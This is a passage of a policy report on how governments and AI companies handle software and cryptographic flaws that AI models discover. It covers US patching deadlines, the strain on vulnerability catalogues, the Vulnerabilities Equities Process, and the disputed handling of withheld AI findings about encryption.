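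If a private embargo includes a company covered by the rule, the Chinese state will therefore probably learn of the flaw within two days. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, traced the sharing of such reports to a body under China's main civilian intelligence agency, though this does not prove that spies used any particular flaw. The sharing gives embargo organisers a reason to tell Chinese suppliers late, which delays patches for those suppliers' customers, including ones outside China.

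### The American order to patch

The main US requirement applies only to civilian federal agencies, and only after a flaw is public. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which combines and updates two earlier orders. One covered internet-facing systems, and the other, from 2021, required agencies to patch every flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities by set dates.

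Under the new order, the deadline depends on how many of four criteria a flaw meets: known attacks, exposure to the internet, serious impact and an attack that can be automated. If all four apply, the agency has three days, according to CyberScoop. It must also carry out a "forensic triage", a check for signs that someone has already broken in. CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting the deadlines.

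Three days is a very short deadline, given that the typical organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to finish patching an exploited flaw. But at one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, Paubox reports. The order specifies which fixes staff can postpone, so they can deal with the urgent ones.

The order has no effect during an embargo, but it makes the day of release more important. An agency can patch within three days only if its supplier has the update ready. Otherwise it has to build the fix itself, find a workaround or take the system offline.

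### Catalogues under strain

The deadlines and rankings depend on public records of which flaws affect which software versions. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the CVE catalogue with CISA funding. In April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it.

Software makers and other authorised bodies assign most CVE numbers themselves, so the catalogue can grow without MITRE handling every flaw. Any of them can still cause delays, as GitHub did when it took weeks to number flaws in rclone. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum on AI vulnerability discovery that MITRE opened on 30 July. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record concerns raised at the forum about the rising volume of reports and changes in the work of processing them.

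NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds information such as severity scores and machine-readable lists of affected products to CVE entries. Scanners use those lists to check whether a company's software has a known flaw. NIST fell far behind in 2024, and in April 2026 it stopped trying to complete every entry. It now prioritizes exploited flaws and software that the federal government uses or considers critical. This is a reasonable way to ration analysts' time, but it leaves out small programs, such as a clinic's booking system, that cheap exploits may make worth attacking.

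More money would help with the backlog, and Rapid7 has called for investment in both services. It also wants records to show whether an AI model has built a working exploit for a flaw and whether several flaws can be combined. This would make the records more useful to defenders but give analysts more to check for each entry.

CISA has fewer people for this work, since its staff fell from around 3,400 to 2,400 during 2025. The agency has to maintain its list of exploited flaws and respond to other agencies that can't meet the patching deadlines. An early warning from a finder is also less useful if nobody at CISA has time to act on it.

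### How the United States decides what to keep

When a US agency discovers a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report the flaw or use it. "Equities" are the competing interests of different parts of the government, such as intelligence agencies' interest in using a flaw and other departments' interest in protecting businesses.

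Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, the agency sends the flaw to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government secrets. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest. They consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it would be for spying or law enforcement. If they can't agree, a board drawn from these agencies votes. Once a year, the board reviews each flaw that is kept secret.

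Wrongly keeping a flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for years and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. After the agency lost control of the exploit, Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue and disrupted British hospitals.

Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process favors secrecy. The public can't easily check this because the decisions are secret. The charter also lets agencies leave some flaws out of the process, such as those covered by a confidentiality agreement with a supplier.

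#### Why AI changes the calculation

Suppose a secret flaw is worth *V* to the government over a year, and the country loses *H* if an enemy finds it in that time. With a rediscovery rate of *r* per year, keeping the flaw makes sense only if

*V* > *H* × (1 − exp(−*r*))

If *H* is $100 million, the expected loss is $5.7 million at the rediscovery rate RAND estimated in 2017 and about $45 million at ten times that rate. A flaw worth $20 million to the spies would be worth keeping secret only in the first case. The formula exaggerates the loss because it treats every rediscovery as hostile, but the loss still rises with the rediscovery rate in the same way.

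A yearly review may also come too late. If a strong open-weight model appears a month after the board decides to keep a flaw secret, the country bears the higher risk for eleven months before anyone has to reconsider. A review after each major model release would better match the timing of the risk.

Michael Daniel coordinated cybersecurity policy at the White House in 2014, when it first publicly described its process for deciding which flaws to disclose. In *After the Flood* (2026), Daniel argues that the process must change because AI is uncovering so many vulnerabilities. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that the conflict between attack and defence is growing as both the US and China learn to find flaws with AI. An agency with thousands of new flaws can give up more of them, but a board of officials cannot decide on that many one by one.

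#### Telling a government early

AI companies now notify governments early about flaws that the companies intend to have fixed, as OpenAI did with PHP. An agency can use the time to protect its own systems and prepare advice for power companies and hospitals. But the officials who are notified may work for, or share information with, people who break into computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

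A spy agency would have little time to use a flaw that is due to be patched in two weeks, so the danger is limited. The danger grows the longer a repair takes, and a weakness in the mathematics of encryption can take years to remove.

### When the mathematics is weak

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A patch can correct a programmer's mistake in an encryption program, but the method itself relies on a mathematical problem that should take an attacker too long to solve in practice. If the problem is easier than cryptographers thought, every program that uses the method is weak, even if it contains no mistakes.

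The owners then have to replace the method. Both ends of a connection must support the new one, so a bank can't switch off the old method until its customers' phones, its card machines and its partners' servers all support the replacement.

Governments had already planned to replace much of today's encryption because a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break it. The replacement, *post-quantum cryptography*, relies on different mathematical problems that should be hard even for such a computer. In late 2026, AI produced two sets of findings relevant to this change, and news coverage often confused the two.

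| | Published findings | Withheld findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What the public knows | Full papers, released on 30 November | That they exist, since 2 December |
| What they affect | Certain mathematical problems behind some post-quantum methods | Some encryption in use today, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Outside review | Cryptographers published an assessment | No public assessment |

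#### What Anthropic published

Anthropic had already reported two improved attacks in July, described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature method, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. People test methods early so that they can find weaknesses like HAWK's before anyone depends on the method and has to replace it.

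The November papers are about *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some post-quantum methods are secure only if certain problems about finding points in these grids are hard. *Structured* lattices follow an extra pattern that makes encryption faster but may also give attackers more to exploit. *Unstructured* lattices lack this pattern.

Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside experts, says the main result is a new quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. Its running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger.

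Such an attack can still be slower at the sizes people use. In a made-up example, an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 2 to the power of 5(log₂ *n*)².

| Problem size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2³²⁰ steps |
| 512 | 2⁵¹² steps | 2⁴⁰⁵ steps |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps | 2⁵⁰⁰ steps |

At size 256, the new attack is less effective than the old one. It gains an advantage only as the problem grows, so lengthening the keys adds less protection than people expected.

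CIRG found that, against NIST's two structured-lattice standards, the real attack needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from practical. It would also need a large quantum computer. Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice methods with ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

The group still expects researchers to improve the attack soon. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, choosing the highest security level that each use can support, and combining methods that rely on different mathematics. It also wants systems that let their owners replace one method quickly, which would better prepare them for other weaknesses that AI finds.

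#### What the two companies withheld

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged owners of the government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum methods faster. Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the change, and British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

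Anthropic and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

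The statement does not make clear whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, that would strongly suggest a third group could find it too.

No one has officially named the affected methods. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the findings merely weaken a method's foundations or break it completely. Increasingly alarming guesses spread online, and NIST did little to stop them. On 3 December, it expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring older ones, but Soghoian points out that it named no methods and seemed to address only the published research.

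Withholding the name of the affected method keeps owners from knowing to replace it first. This matters less than it would for an ordinary flaw, because owners already needed to replace all the methods that a quantum computer could break, and they can start without knowing which of them AI has weakened. Naming the method could help attackers much more than owners. In the OCaml case, a rough idea of the flaw was enough for AI agents to find it.

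Soghoian worries more that panic will make organisations rush replacements, which costs more and can take important systems down. He cites the aviation agency's November outage as a warning that network changes can cause such failures.

#### Data that attackers have already copied

A new encryption method protects only the messages that people send after they adopt it. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can break the encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has expressed the problem as an inequality: if data must stay secret for *X* years and replacing the old method takes *Y* years, the old method must stay secure for at least *X* + *Y* years. If a hospital must keep records private for ten years and needs three years to replace its encryption, the old method must stay secure for at least 13 years. If it fails in year eight, attackers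 can read any records they copied earlier, and no patch can prevent that.

Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadline for replacing the old methods from several years away to the first half of 2027, and set an earlier one for their most important systems. Most organisations will probably take longer, because they have fewer engineers and don't know what the two companies know.

The chance that the withheld findings stay secret for two years is 89% at RAND's rediscovery rate and 31% at ten times that rate. Neither rate is based on mathematical discoveries, which may be much harder to repeat than the discovery of a software flaw. Even so, secrecy that seems safe for 30 days may be unlikely to last two years.

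### The reported request for a pause

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter. The companies' joint statement two days later announced no pause.

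The NSA has since disputed that it is slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the agency's efforts as in some ways like "a secret regulatory regime". The exact request, and how far the companies complied, therefore remain in dispute.

A pause could prevent new findings from being leaked or stolen, though it could not undo existing ones. That would matter most if the American companies were years ahead of everyone else, because theft would then be an enemy's quickest way to get their work. If others are only months behind, a pause mainly delays when defenders start replacing a weak method.

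Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, expects others to make the same discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports telling security agencies about dangerous findings privately and allowing time to assess and repair them. But she distinguishes this caution about publishing from slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that commercial interest.

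Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in their statement and add that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Writing for a technology policy think tank, Castro (2026) similarly argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

Their case is strongest for methods that few people use yet, such as HAWK, because a weakness found early takes almost no work to fix. It is weaker for a method already on billions of devices, where a new discovery creates a secret that people must keep for years. Defenders may already be replacing that method as fast as they can. A better attack would then do little to change their plans, while a leak would do great harm. A short delay limited to research on such widely used methods could be reasonable, but a general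 pause would also stop the testing of new methods that everyone is about to rely on.

It also matters who supervises the research. A small team working closely with the NSA would give the agency early knowledge of every weakness it found, and the NSA gains intelligence from weak encryption abroad. Soghoian doubts that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He thinks people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in any decision to keep such a weakness secret, because exploiting it could harm the world economy. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, would be an obvious participant, along with independent cryptographers like those who reviewed the lattice papers.
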